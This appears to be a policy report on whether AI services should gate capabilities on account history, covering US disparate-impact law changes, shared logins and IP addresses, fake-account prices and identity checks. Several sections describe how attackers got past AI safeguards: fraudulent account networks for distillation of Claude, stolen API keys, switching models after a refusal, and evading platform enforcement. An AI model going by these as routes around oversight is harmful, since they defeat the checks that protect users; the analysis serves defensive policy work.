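The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the existing federal guidelines on employment were unconstitutional. Under its interpretation, Knappenberger reports, an employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and a challenger would need an alternative that works equally well. An AI company could meet that standard much more easily than the traditional one, since usage history plausibly has some value as evidence. Courts do not have to accept the office's view.

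The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These may include the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule. Even if the rule were withdrawn, any company could still use its arithmetic to check its own gate.

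The change most relevant to chatbot users came from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair treatment of consumers. In August 2026 it gave up discrimination cases based on disparate impact, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported. The commission argued that such cases exceed its authority. A user who complains of unequal access to AI therefore cannot expect the commission's help without evidence of intentional discrimination.

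Lending law has changed too. Since 1977, federal credit rules had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral scoring rule could be unlawful because of its results. The CFPB's new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, ends this test for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The bureau argues that the act's text does not authorise claims based on effects, though it acknowledges that reports from both houses of Congress in the 1970s supported the old interpretation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

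*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit against the rule, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October by the National Urban League and an association of community development groups. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described it as the second such suit. A lawyer for the plaintiffs' side argued that credit discrimination persists in disguised forms as lenders adopt AI.

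Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under federal housing law, and that the CFPB's rule does not alter state laws that allow such claims. A challenge to an AI gate may therefore have a better chance through the states than through federal agencies. But a user would still have to show that her state's law covers online services and protects the group the gate disadvantages.

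## Shared accounts, institutional accounts and unreliable connections

An account's history describes a person accurately only if that person produced all of it. When several people use one account, phone or internet address, a safety check that treats them as one user combines their behaviour into a single score. An honest person can then lose access because of someone else's request, and the good behaviour of the others can let a dangerous person pass.

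### Households and borrowed phones

*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 245 people in South Korea who shared accounts on AI services, mainly ChatGPT. About 45% shared with family, 26% with friends and 23% with colleagues. The average account had about three users, but a fifth of respondents didn't know how many people used theirs. The survey doesn't show how common sharing is, because it excluded people who didn't share.

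Many people share to save money. One interviewee gave a friend access because the friend couldn't easily afford $20 a month. About 8% of respondents shared with strangers, and some interviewees did so through websites that sort customers into groups and periodically send them new login details. *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth* (2026) found people in Saudi Arabia who had bought shared ChatGPT subscriptions through advertisements on X and then seen intimate details about earlier users. Buyers of such a subscription also inherit any violations by the account's other users.

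Some Saudi parents shared a ChatGPT account with their children, partly to monitor them. An age prediction model must classify the whole account as adult or teenage, so either the child gets the adult version or the parent loses it. The parent could verify their age with a selfie, but OpenAI would then stop running age prediction on the account, and the child would have adult access too.

OpenAI forbids account sharing in its terms of service, so people who share accounts have broken a rule. The company also has good reason to distrust a usage record that several people produced. But splitting a subscription to save money is weak evidence that someone would misuse a dangerous capability.

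Sharing a phone is often not the user's choice. Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women*, studied women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh whose families expected them to share their phones and let relatives see what they did on them. The women protected their privacy by locking phones and apps, deleting content, using private modes, or avoiding some technology. Some of these habits would also leave little record of their use. For example, a woman who always opens a chatbot in a private window without logging in may look like a new visitor every time.

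The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how many women share phones, and it predates today's chatbots. Writing about Bangladesh in *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Haque, Haider and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that many security systems wrongly assume each device has one owner. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, estimates that 383 million women in low- and middle-income countries did not own a phone in 2025. Many of them could get online only by borrowing a device. According to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet*, women in South Asia are 25% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

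### When a whole school uses one login

Large companies often buy managed accounts, which give each employee a separate login under the company's contract, so the AI service can tell employees apart. A small charity, school or library may instead buy one ordinary subscription and share the password. Song and colleagues found workplaces where five to 30 people used a single login, often to avoid paying for individual licences. One team leader monitored the account but could not control how people used it.

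Suppose that each person has a 1% chance of triggering a safety filter in a school term, and that one flag is enough for the service to restrict the account. (Both figures are invented.) If n people share the account and their flags are independent, the chance that the service restricts it is:

1 − 0.99^n

| People | Chance that a shared account is restricted | Average number who lose access, shared login | Average number who lose access, separate logins |
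|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 26% | 7.8 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 95% | 285 | 3 |

People who share a login are individually no more dangerous than someone with her own account. But when 30 people share one login, a flag on any of them affects everyone, so 26 times as many people lose access as with separate logins. Over a school year of three terms, the shared account has a 60% chance of being restricted at least once.

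In practice, flags are often not independent. If a chemistry teacher sets a question about an explosive reaction, half the class may trigger the filter on the same afternoon. For the same average number of flags, clustering makes an account less likely to be flagged at all in a term, but an account that is flagged may get 15 flags at once and look much worse.

Sharing an account helps users pass a gate that counts clean interactions. Thirty people with five interactions a week each would together reach 299 in two weeks, whereas one of them alone would need 60 weeks. Someone who joined the charity yesterday would benefit from the other users' record, but so would a dangerous user. If one of the 30 breaks the rules in 20% of interactions and the others never do, the account's violation rate is only about 0.7%, which is below the 1% limit in the earlier examples. The service therefore has both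 security and fairness reasons to find out how many people use an account.

Belonging to an organisation can also make access easier. OpenAI's Daybreak programme for security work, for example, has a tier only for organisations. An organisation can sign a contract, keep logs and vouch for its staff, so a company's new analyst might get a security tool on her first day that an independent researcher couldn't get after five years of careful use. Staff at a charity with one shared consumer login may miss this advantage because the service doesn't recognise them as an organisation, and they may also be penalised for one another's flags.

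### Blocking one user instead of everyone

Many people use AI through apps that developers have built on an AI company's API. The company sees requests from the developer's organisation and may not know which of the app's users sent them. OpenAI addresses this with the *safety identifier*, a code that the developer attaches to each request to show which user it came from. OpenAI suggests making the code by *hashing* an email address or username, which means scrambling it so that the same input always gives the same code but the code doesn't directly reveal the original. For people who aren't logged in, developers can send a code for the session instead, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*.

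OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, and may delay answers to suspicious users while it runs more checks. If it is highly confident that a user has violated its policies, it blocks that user's identifier. It currently applies these restrictions to risky activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", so a user it blocks by mistake cannot regain access under the same identifier.

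If an organisation's requests repeatedly exceed OpenAI's high-risk thresholds, OpenAI sends a warning. If this continues past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI says this can happen even when the developer uses identifiers.

The rules for cybersecurity are milder. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a whole organisation that doesn't send identifiers. If the organisation sends them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after a human review and warnings.

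In the school example, separate identifiers would reduce the average number of pupils who lose access each term from 285 to three. But those three pupils' violations could still count against the school. OpenAI doesn't say in its guidance how many violations count as "repeated", or whether the number depends on the size of the organisation. If the number is the same for every organisation, a school of 3,000 pupils would reach it sooner than a school of 300 equally well-behaved pupils.

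Identifiers also fail when one code covers several people. If a library's app used the same code for everyone at a public computer, one reader's violation would block all later readers at that computer. If the app created a new code for every session, the next reader would be unaffected, but the person who broke the rules could return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem, and a library that wants to serve people anonymously can't fully avoid it.

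OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, so whether an honest user has this protection depends on the app's developer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how developers who reach AI models through Vercel's service can send identifiers to Anthropic and Meta as well.

### How hundreds of people come to share one internet address

Websites without user accounts often judge visitors by their *IP address*, the number other computers use to send replies to them. The older and still common form, IPv4, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, while 6.3 billion people now use the internet. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago. By the early 2010s, the bodies that distribute addresses had almost none left for countries where internet use grew later.

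Internet providers deal with the shortage of addresses by making customers share them. A home router already gives all the devices in a household one public address. With *carrier-grade NAT*, the provider puts many households or phones behind a single public address. Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. The newer IPv6 system has more than enough addresses, but many networks don't yet offer it.

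Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured this sharing at Akamai, a company that delivers content for many websites. One household's traffic is erratic, but when the researchers combined about 75 households, the irregularities cancelled out and left a smooth daily wave. They looked for single addresses with this pattern over three weekdays in July 2025 and estimated that each served at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

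These shared addresses made up 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses but sent 41% of IPv4 traffic. They sent 29% of the traffic in Europe, 32% in North America, more than half in Africa and Asia, and 97% in Somalia. The figures measure traffic rather than people, and the researchers designed the method to miss some shared addresses rather than wrongly include others.

Mobile networks partly explain the regional differences. They carried 66% of the heavily shared traffic from African internet providers, compared with 26% in North America. Mobile also accounted for 84% of broadband connections in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2025* (2025). IPv6 has helped African users little so far, since less than a fifth of the continent's heavily shared traffic came from connections that also had it.

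A security rule that treats each address as one person creates the same problem the school had. If 75 subscribers share an address and each has a 1% chance of triggering a block, there is a 53% chance that at least one will. Limits on requests can fail even when nobody does anything wrong. If a website allows 100 requests a minute from each address, 75 people sharing one will exceed the limit if they each send two a minute.

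Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users* (2025), looked for this effect at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks. They trained a model to recognise carrier-grade NAT addresses, which many users share, and found that Cloudflare's customers limited requests from these addresses three times as often as requests from other addresses. But on average, 7% of requests from the shared addresses appeared to come from bots, compared with 13.1% for the others.

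The averages make shared addresses look safer than they probably are. The median share of traffic that came from bots was almost the same for shared and unshared addresses, at 4.8% and 4.7%, but the average for unshared addresses was higher because some of them sent only bot traffic. The study therefore shows that a typical shared address was no worse than a typical unshared one, although websites limited shared addresses far more often. The likely cause is the rules that Cloudflare's customers set, since Cloudflare's bot detection did not seem to be biased against shared addresses. The study relies on Cloudflare's own estimates of which requests came from bots.

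Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia depends on carrier-grade NAT, which lets many customers share one IP address, and in Africa more people seem to share each address. A per-address limit that looks neutral to a website owner in Europe may therefore slow down far more honest visitors in Nigeria than in Germany.

It is less clear how much this matters for AI. A chatbot that requires users to log in can count each account's requests separately, and OpenAI, Discord and Roblox don't list internet addresses among the signals for their age models. But OpenAI tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model for security work, to set up a list of approved addresses before they send requests. This is simple for a company with its own fixed address, but a small security team on a mobile connection might have to list an address that it shares with hundreds of strangers, and update the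 list whenever its provider changes the address.

### Websites that block whole regions

Some websites refuse visitors from an entire country or continent. In *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions*, Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues (2018) tried to load 7,081 web addresses from 16 connections around the world. They found 42 sites that always worked in the United States but never in Pakistan, and confirmed that 14 of them were doing the blocking themselves. They also found 19 sites that always worked in the United States but never from their connections in Africa, and confirmed that 13 of those were doing the blocking.

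These numbers are small, but the researchers deliberately counted only the clearest cases. They left out any site that worked even once from Pakistan or that failed in different ways on different days. Many of the sites that blocked Pakistan were in India, so the blocking was not just rich countries excluding poor ones.

The researchers could rarely tell why a site had blocked a region. Posts on web forums suggested that some site owners feared fraud and others didn't think visitors from these regions were worth the cost of serving. One dating site said it blocked all traffic from Africa. The researchers compared such blocks to disparate impact, which may turn out to be justified.

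Other blocks have a legal cause. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) found that country-based blocking was most common for users in Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia, especially on financial sites, and thought US sanctions were the likely reason. Good conduct would not exempt an honest user from a sanctions rule, whereas a website worried about fraud could judge visitors individually if it was willing to pay for the checks. Both studies are eight years old and tested ordinary websites, so they don't show whether AI companies block regions out of fear of misuse.

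### When the connection makes a user look irregular

A gate that rewards regular use also rewards people with reliable connections. Afroz and colleagues cite an earlier study of a village in Zambia that reached the internet through one satellite link. About 4.6% of the responses there were error messages, which the researchers attributed to an overloaded server. If a chatbot conversation took 20 requests and each failed independently at that rate, 61% of conversations would have at least one error. The user might log in again, send the same question three times or give up. Depending on how the service keeps records, these actions could look like several short sessions, an automated program or a loss of interest.

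Longer interruptions do more damage. The invented rule from earlier requires activity in at least ten of the past 13 weeks. A woman who wants to use a chatbot every week, but has no working connection in one week out of four, at random, will fail it about 42% of the time. Her record would look the same if she had chosen not to use the service in those weeks.

The risk of such gaps is greatest where data is expensive. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports that a basic mobile data plan in the least developed countries typically costs 6.1% of average income, compared with a common affordability target of 2%. Someone who runs out of data on the 20th of each month may be unable to use the service until the next month begins. The average mobile subscription uses 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones, but the gap in chatbot use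 may be much smaller because text conversations need very little data.

ITU estimates that 76% of the world's population is online in 2026, which leaves two billion people offline. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, and 82% in cities compared with 63% in rural areas. Many of the people who come online next will therefore be rural or poor. They will start with no history on any service, and many will depend on a mobile connection.

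People can also face extra login checks when their internet address changes. This happens when a phone moves from home Wi-Fi to a mobile network, and providers also reassign addresses from time to time. A *VPN* sends a person's traffic through another computer, so the service sees that computer's address and location instead. A journalist who uses one to avoid censorship may seem to move from Turkey to Canada in five minutes, and may have the same address as people who use the VPN for fraud.

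Phone numbers also change hands, because mobile operators give disused numbers to new customers. Someone who receives one may find it already linked to a stranger's account, perhaps one that the service has banned. The previous owner can no longer receive codes at that number.

Whatever triggers a step-up check can also stop the user from passing it. When a colleague of Afroz and her co-authors tried to use PayPal in Ghana, the site asked for a code from her phone, which was in the United States. Accepting another proof of identity, such as a code saved before she travelled, would have avoided this.

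No published study has measured whether AI services wrongly hold back people on shared or unreliable connections more often than other people. The companies could find out from data they already have. Hsu and colleagues' method needs only the number of requests per hour from each address, so a company with enough traffic could identify heavily shared addresses without reading anyone's messages. It could then check whether honest users on those addresses wait longer for access than users elsewhere.

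## How well account history predicts and deters misuse

The delays and mistaken refusals would be easier to accept if an account's history predicted misuse well. A service can give four reasons for considering that history. People who expect a ban will use new accounts because they are easy to create. A waiting period delays the use of each replacement account. A long record gives the company more to examine. Established users also have something to lose, which keeps them honest in Friedman and Resnick's model.

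First-time Wikipedia editors make damaging edits at roughly five times the rate of experienced editors, the clearest measured difference between new and experienced users. No AI company appears to have published a comparable figure for new and old accounts. Even if new AI accounts were five times as likely to be abusive, most would still belong to honest people. For example, if one established account in 10,000 and one new account in 2,000 were abusive (both figures are invented), refusing every new account would block 1,999 honest people for each abuser.

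### Why a service might count history

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted help with a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The user said that social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. These quick removals fit the idea that offenders rely on new, disposable accounts, but platforms may also watch new accounts more closely, so the removals don't show what share of abuse comes from new accounts.

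The same case shows why a longer record can help investigators. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a report on the campaign's progress. OpenAI's investigators could see from the two requests that the campaign had gone ahead. Some scam workers in Cambodia revealed their work more directly, giving their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

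Anthropic uses automated summaries to search large numbers of conversations for patterns of misuse. A long account history helps with this only if the company examines what people wrote. A check that only counted interactions with no recorded violation would have rated the scam workers as more trustworthy each week.

There is less evidence that offenders behave better when they have an established account to lose. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who wanted their fake social media accounts to stay credible and usable for a long time. They protected the accounts by studying how Facebook enforces its rules, keeping the accounts' activity separate and creating backups. The operators took more care to avoid getting caught because the accounts were valuable to them, but they continued the campaign.

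### What a fake account costs

Many platforms text a code to new users to check that they have a real phone number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), by Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, presents an index that tracks the daily market price of faking this check on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

Over the year to July 2025, a fake verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Roozenbeek called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

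A working account costs more than the advertised price, because some purchases fail. The researchers succeeded in verifying fake American Facebook accounts in 21% of attempts with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If both charged $0.26 per attempt, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first seller and less than $0.29 from the second. The university gives no price for chatbot accounts, which may be harder or easier to verify.

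These prices allow a rough estimate of what a tenure rule adds to the cost of an attack. Suppose a service makes new accounts wait 90 days for a capability, and an attacker loses one account a day to bans. The attacker must open 90 accounts in advance, for about $23 at the average American price, and then open one a day to replace those lost. The rule delays the first attack by three months. After that, each attack costs $0.26, the same as without the rule.

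Waiting costs the attacker more if the company looks for fake accounts in the meantime. If it finds and closes 2% of them each day, only 16% survive for 90 days, so the attacker must open about six accounts for each one that lasts long enough. That raises the cost to $1.60. A rule that also requires a $20 monthly subscription would add as much as $60 per account. (The rule, the detection rate and the subscription are invented.) Honest newcomers would have to pay the subscription too.

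An attacker with money may be able to buy an established account instead of waiting for a new one to age. *Account Farmers and Sellers*, by the security company DomainTools, describes advertisements for "high trust" Google advertising accounts at prices from £5 to €300, and for accounts that had already passed China's identity check. The advertisements don't prove that the accounts work. But where such a market exists, a tenure rule can cost an attacker no more than the price of an established account.

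The Cambridge researchers think more expensive SIM cards probably reduce abuse. Most honest people already have a phone number, so a phone check costs them nothing extra, but it is an obstacle for the women described earlier who go online with borrowed phones. Attackers can often avoid expensive countries, because a Facebook account registered in one country can be used in another. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are harder to use this way because other users can see the number's country. In the month before national elections, the price of fake verifications rose 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp.

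### What tenure, regularity and volume each measure

Safety checks often combine tenure, regularity and volume into one score, but each has a different weakness.

Tenure is the easiest signal to fake, because an account gets older even if nobody uses it. OpenAI found that one X account that joined the campaign against Takaichi in November 2025 had posted nine replies over five days in January and then nothing for ten months. It would have met a six-month tenure requirement but not a requirement for regular activity. OpenAI also describes a Facebook page called "Kenya Watchtower" that was previously named "Farmtown5", which suggests that a Russian-linked operation had acquired it from someone else. If so, the page's early history reflects a different owner's activity.

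Regular activity takes more work to fake, but people who deceive others for a living often produce it naturally. OpenAI banned a group of accounts, probably from China, used to draft emails from a fake consulting firm to American officials and analysts. The accounts were mostly active during Chinese business hours. The Cambodian scammers had separate departments for finding victims, receiving them and supervising staff, and used ChatGPT to write daily reports. These offenders' use would look more regular than that of the tax adviser or the carer in the earlier examples.

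Most people who use a chatbot during office hours are honest, so regular use could still be weak evidence in a user's favour. The reports don't give the figures needed to test this; they show only that some organised offenders would pass a check for regular use.

Heavy use can be a sign of either low or high risk. A long run of harmless requests is reassuring when the danger is a single harmful answer, but not when the harm comes from the number of requests, as it does when a company copies a rival's model.

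### How companies copy a rival's AI model

*Distillation* means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually a more capable one. AI companies do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

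The average account therefore had about 670 exchanges, more than twice as many as the invented 300-interaction gate requires. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so its average was at least 3,400. That would meet even the strictest standard in the earlier table, which requires 2,995 clean interactions. Anthropic doesn't give the period or say how evenly the companies divided the work among their accounts, so we can't tell how many accounts would have met a 90-day deadline.

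Many of those interactions would probably have looked clean. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which many honest users might write. The company saw a problem when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also had identical patterns of use, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. A service that scored each account separately could have missed these signs of coordination and rewarded the copiers for their heavy use.

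Limiting each account's volume would have made the copying harder, but perhaps not by much. With a limit of 300 exchanges per account, the three companies would have needed about 53,000 accounts instead of 24,000. At the average American price, the extra phone verifications would have cost about $7,600.

Bans had a limited effect because new accounts replaced the banned ones. The copiers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. During its campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A tenure rule would not have slowed that switch if the accounts were already old enough.

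Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the episode to argue for restrictions it already supported on exporting advanced chips to China. It bases the accusations partly on account data that outsiders can't check. But Just Security reports that OpenAI also complained, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions to collect its models' answers.

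In response, Anthropic tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small firms now face those stricter checks too.

### What threat reports say about known offenders

If account history predicted misuse well, most of the offenders AI companies catch should have new accounts. The public reports don't show whether they do. OpenAI often says when offenders opened their social media accounts, but in the cases described here it doesn't say when they opened their ChatGPT accounts.

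Some newcomers are returning offenders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. Separately, OpenAI (2025) found one Russian-speaking operator using several ChatGPT accounts to develop malicious software. These cases support some suspicion of newcomers, but they don't show what share of them are returning offenders.

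Attackers can also use an account with someone else's history. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole several API keys. These are secret codes that let a program use a customer's account. The suspects used one of the keys to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A safety check based on account history would have given them whatever trust the key's owner had earned.

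At least some offenders were paying customers. The romance scam in Cambodia involved a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that at least some of them paid too. OpenAI does not say in its February or June reports whether any offenders had proved their identity, so neither report can show how well an identity check would have worked.

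The reports are also a poor sample of misuse. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". Companies can describe only the offenders they catch, and a patient offender with a convincing history is among the hardest to catch. OpenAI's investigation of a Russian-linked operation in Africa started with a lead from Meta, and the one described in its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) started with a lead from WhatsApp. Evidence from outside the account may therefore matter as much as the account's history.

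Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against it. This could mean that safeguards on the model itself work better than judging users by their history. But attackers may also have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some attacks.

### Whether attackers switch to another model

A safety check can keep someone from using one model without preventing the harm. After ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operators apparently went ahead without it. In their reports, they mentioned running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers, where no outside company can check a user's history.

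The refusal might still have made the campaign less effective. OpenAI found that the campaign's YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each and that most of its posts on X got no response. But the campaign about American data centres in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT and also attracted little attention, so these cases don't show that losing access to ChatGPT made much difference.

The attacks on South Korean banks in autumn 2026 are a harder test because they did serious damage. Park (2026) reported that attackers had hit seven financial firms within days and exposed information on more than 67,000 people, in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*. By 9 October, at least nine banks had reported attacks or been named as targets in local media, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI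 Agent* (2026).

The security company CrowdStrike investigated the campaign in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a free, open-source tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks that relies on whichever language model the user connects. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, lists three models that CrowdStrike identified: DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6. DeepSeek was the main model used with ARTEX, and the attacker probably reached it through a reseller, according to the CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026).

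Claude's role is less clear. The attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but ran some sessions on GLM and Grok instead of a Claude model. According to Claims Journal, CrowdStrike said the attacker asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data and had it write a CV for a security researcher. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The news reports don't give the age of the attacker's accounts.

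If Anthropic had let only users with a year of history ask Claude about hacking, a newcomer could still have used ARTEX with DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had introduced the same rule, it might have judged the reseller's account instead of the attacker's, and a reseller with many customers would probably have a long record of regular, heavy use. The rule would have stopped this attacker only if it had covered every sufficiently capable model and every reseller.

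CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a second campaign in which the attacker also had more than one model available and combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another company's commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to a group with links to China that targeted more than 200 organisations.

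Neither case proves that gates are useless. We can't tell from successful attacks how many people gave up at a gate, and an attacker who has to use a weaker model may do less damage. Gates should help most when the restricted model can do something that no easily available model can. That benefit will shrink as other models catch up, but honest newcomers will wait just as long.

The suspected bank attacker was also careless. Avis (2026) points out in *Papers at the Front Door* that CrowdStrike traced the suspect without any identity check, through files left open on the internet. The files included the suspect's CV, which gave an age and a location. Nothing in them suggests that a year of account history would have made this person less dangerous.

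### Which misuse a history check can catch

History checks are most useful against careless abuse that depends on volume. In an invented example, a spammer can send 5,000 messages a day from each account, and the service detects spam accounts after three days, so each account sends 15,000 messages. Limiting new accounts to 20 messages a day would reduce that to 60. An honest newcomer who sends five messages a day would never reach the limit, so the service could prevent most of the spam without refusing her anything.

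A patient organisation can meet almost any requirement that an ordinary customer can. OpenAI reports that the Russian-linked network Rybar used ChatGPT to draft plans for covert political campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had a proposed budget of up to $600,000 a year. Keeping 100 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month for three months would cost $6,000, or 1% of that budget. While they waited, the operators could use the accounts for translation and office work, as many offenders already do.

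One-time misuse is even harder to predict. Someone might use a chatbot honestly for years and then decide to attack a former employer. They would have no earlier violations to find, and might not mind losing the account. This person would pass a history check that the clinic technician in the earlier example would fail.

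## Identity checks, sponsors, narrower blocks and appeals

The technician whose clinic is under attack tonight can't wait a year to qualify for access, so she needs a check she can pass on her first day. She could prove who she is, ask an organisation to vouch for her, put down a deposit or accept closer monitoring. The service could also judge her request without considering her history. Each option lets in some people whom a history check refuses, but shuts out others.

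### What an identity check adds

A passport check can identify the person behind an account, but it doesn't show whether they are honest. Its main benefit is that bans last, because the company can recognise a banned person who returns with a new email address. The check resembles the single pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick preferred, except that the company or its contractor learns the person's real name.

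OpenAI and Anthropic both use identity checks to decide who gets fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Anthropic's has had three tiers since 6 October 2026, when the company announced them in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of the work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents |
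| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Authorised security assessments, vulnerability research |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits |
| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on power grids and similar systems |

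Neither company lists an old or busy account among its requirements, although OpenAI weighs unspecified "risk considerations", which could include past use. The technician could apply for Blue or Defense Access on the day she signed up. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, gives a two-day target for deciding on Defense Access. Two days is too slow for an attack already under way, but much faster than building up a year of history.

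OpenAI requires individuals who want Daybreak Blue to have an ID, a paid plan, stricter login settings and a physical security key (a small device that proves the owner is the one logging in). A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. These rules make it harder for a thief to take over a trusted account, as the suspected ShinyHunters members did with stolen API keys, but they don't show what the owner intends to do. A security key usually costs tens of dollars, and an owner who loses all her security keys and recovery codes may lose the account for good.

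Individuals who pass the checks also get less access than organisations. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's strongest general models, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation with Red. An independent researcher who passes every check can still face ordinary refusals on those models. Anthropic's Defense Access does include the company's most capable models, with safeguards adjusted to the tier.

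For Anthropic's higher tiers, a small security-testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago. It also needs two certified testers and a recent test report, contract or client reference. This still rewards tenure, but it is fairer than requiring a year on a single chatbot, because the firm could have earned its record anywhere. A firm already publicly credited with finding a software flaw can use that instead.

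Some applicants can do nothing to qualify. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons the company might refuse an organisation, including the laws of the country where the organisation operates, the risk that a government could force it to hand over access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police bodies. An honest firm can therefore be shut out because of its country, like a user blocked by sanctions.

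### Who fails an identity check

The first obstacle is having the right document. Anthropic accepts original passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries, according to *Identity verification on Claude*, and may also ask for a live selfie. It refuses photocopies, student cards, temporary paper IDs and digital licences stored on a phone. The check usually takes less than five minutes for someone who has one of the accepted documents. A person waiting for a replacement licence, or a refugee whose only document is a paper certificate, may be unable to pass it.

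In recent years, the World Bank has estimated that 800 to 850 million people have no official ID, about half of them children. Roughly 400 million adults therefore can't use an identity check in place of a long record of use. Many more have an ID that has expired or that a camera can't read.

People with valid documents also fail identity checks. The US General Services Administration (GSA) recruited 3,991 people to test five commercial identity verification products between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants photographed their IDs and faces with their own phones, as real applicants would. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses how often each product, identified by an alias, rejected a genuine person.

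| Product | Genuine people rejected | Groups outside the margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | None |
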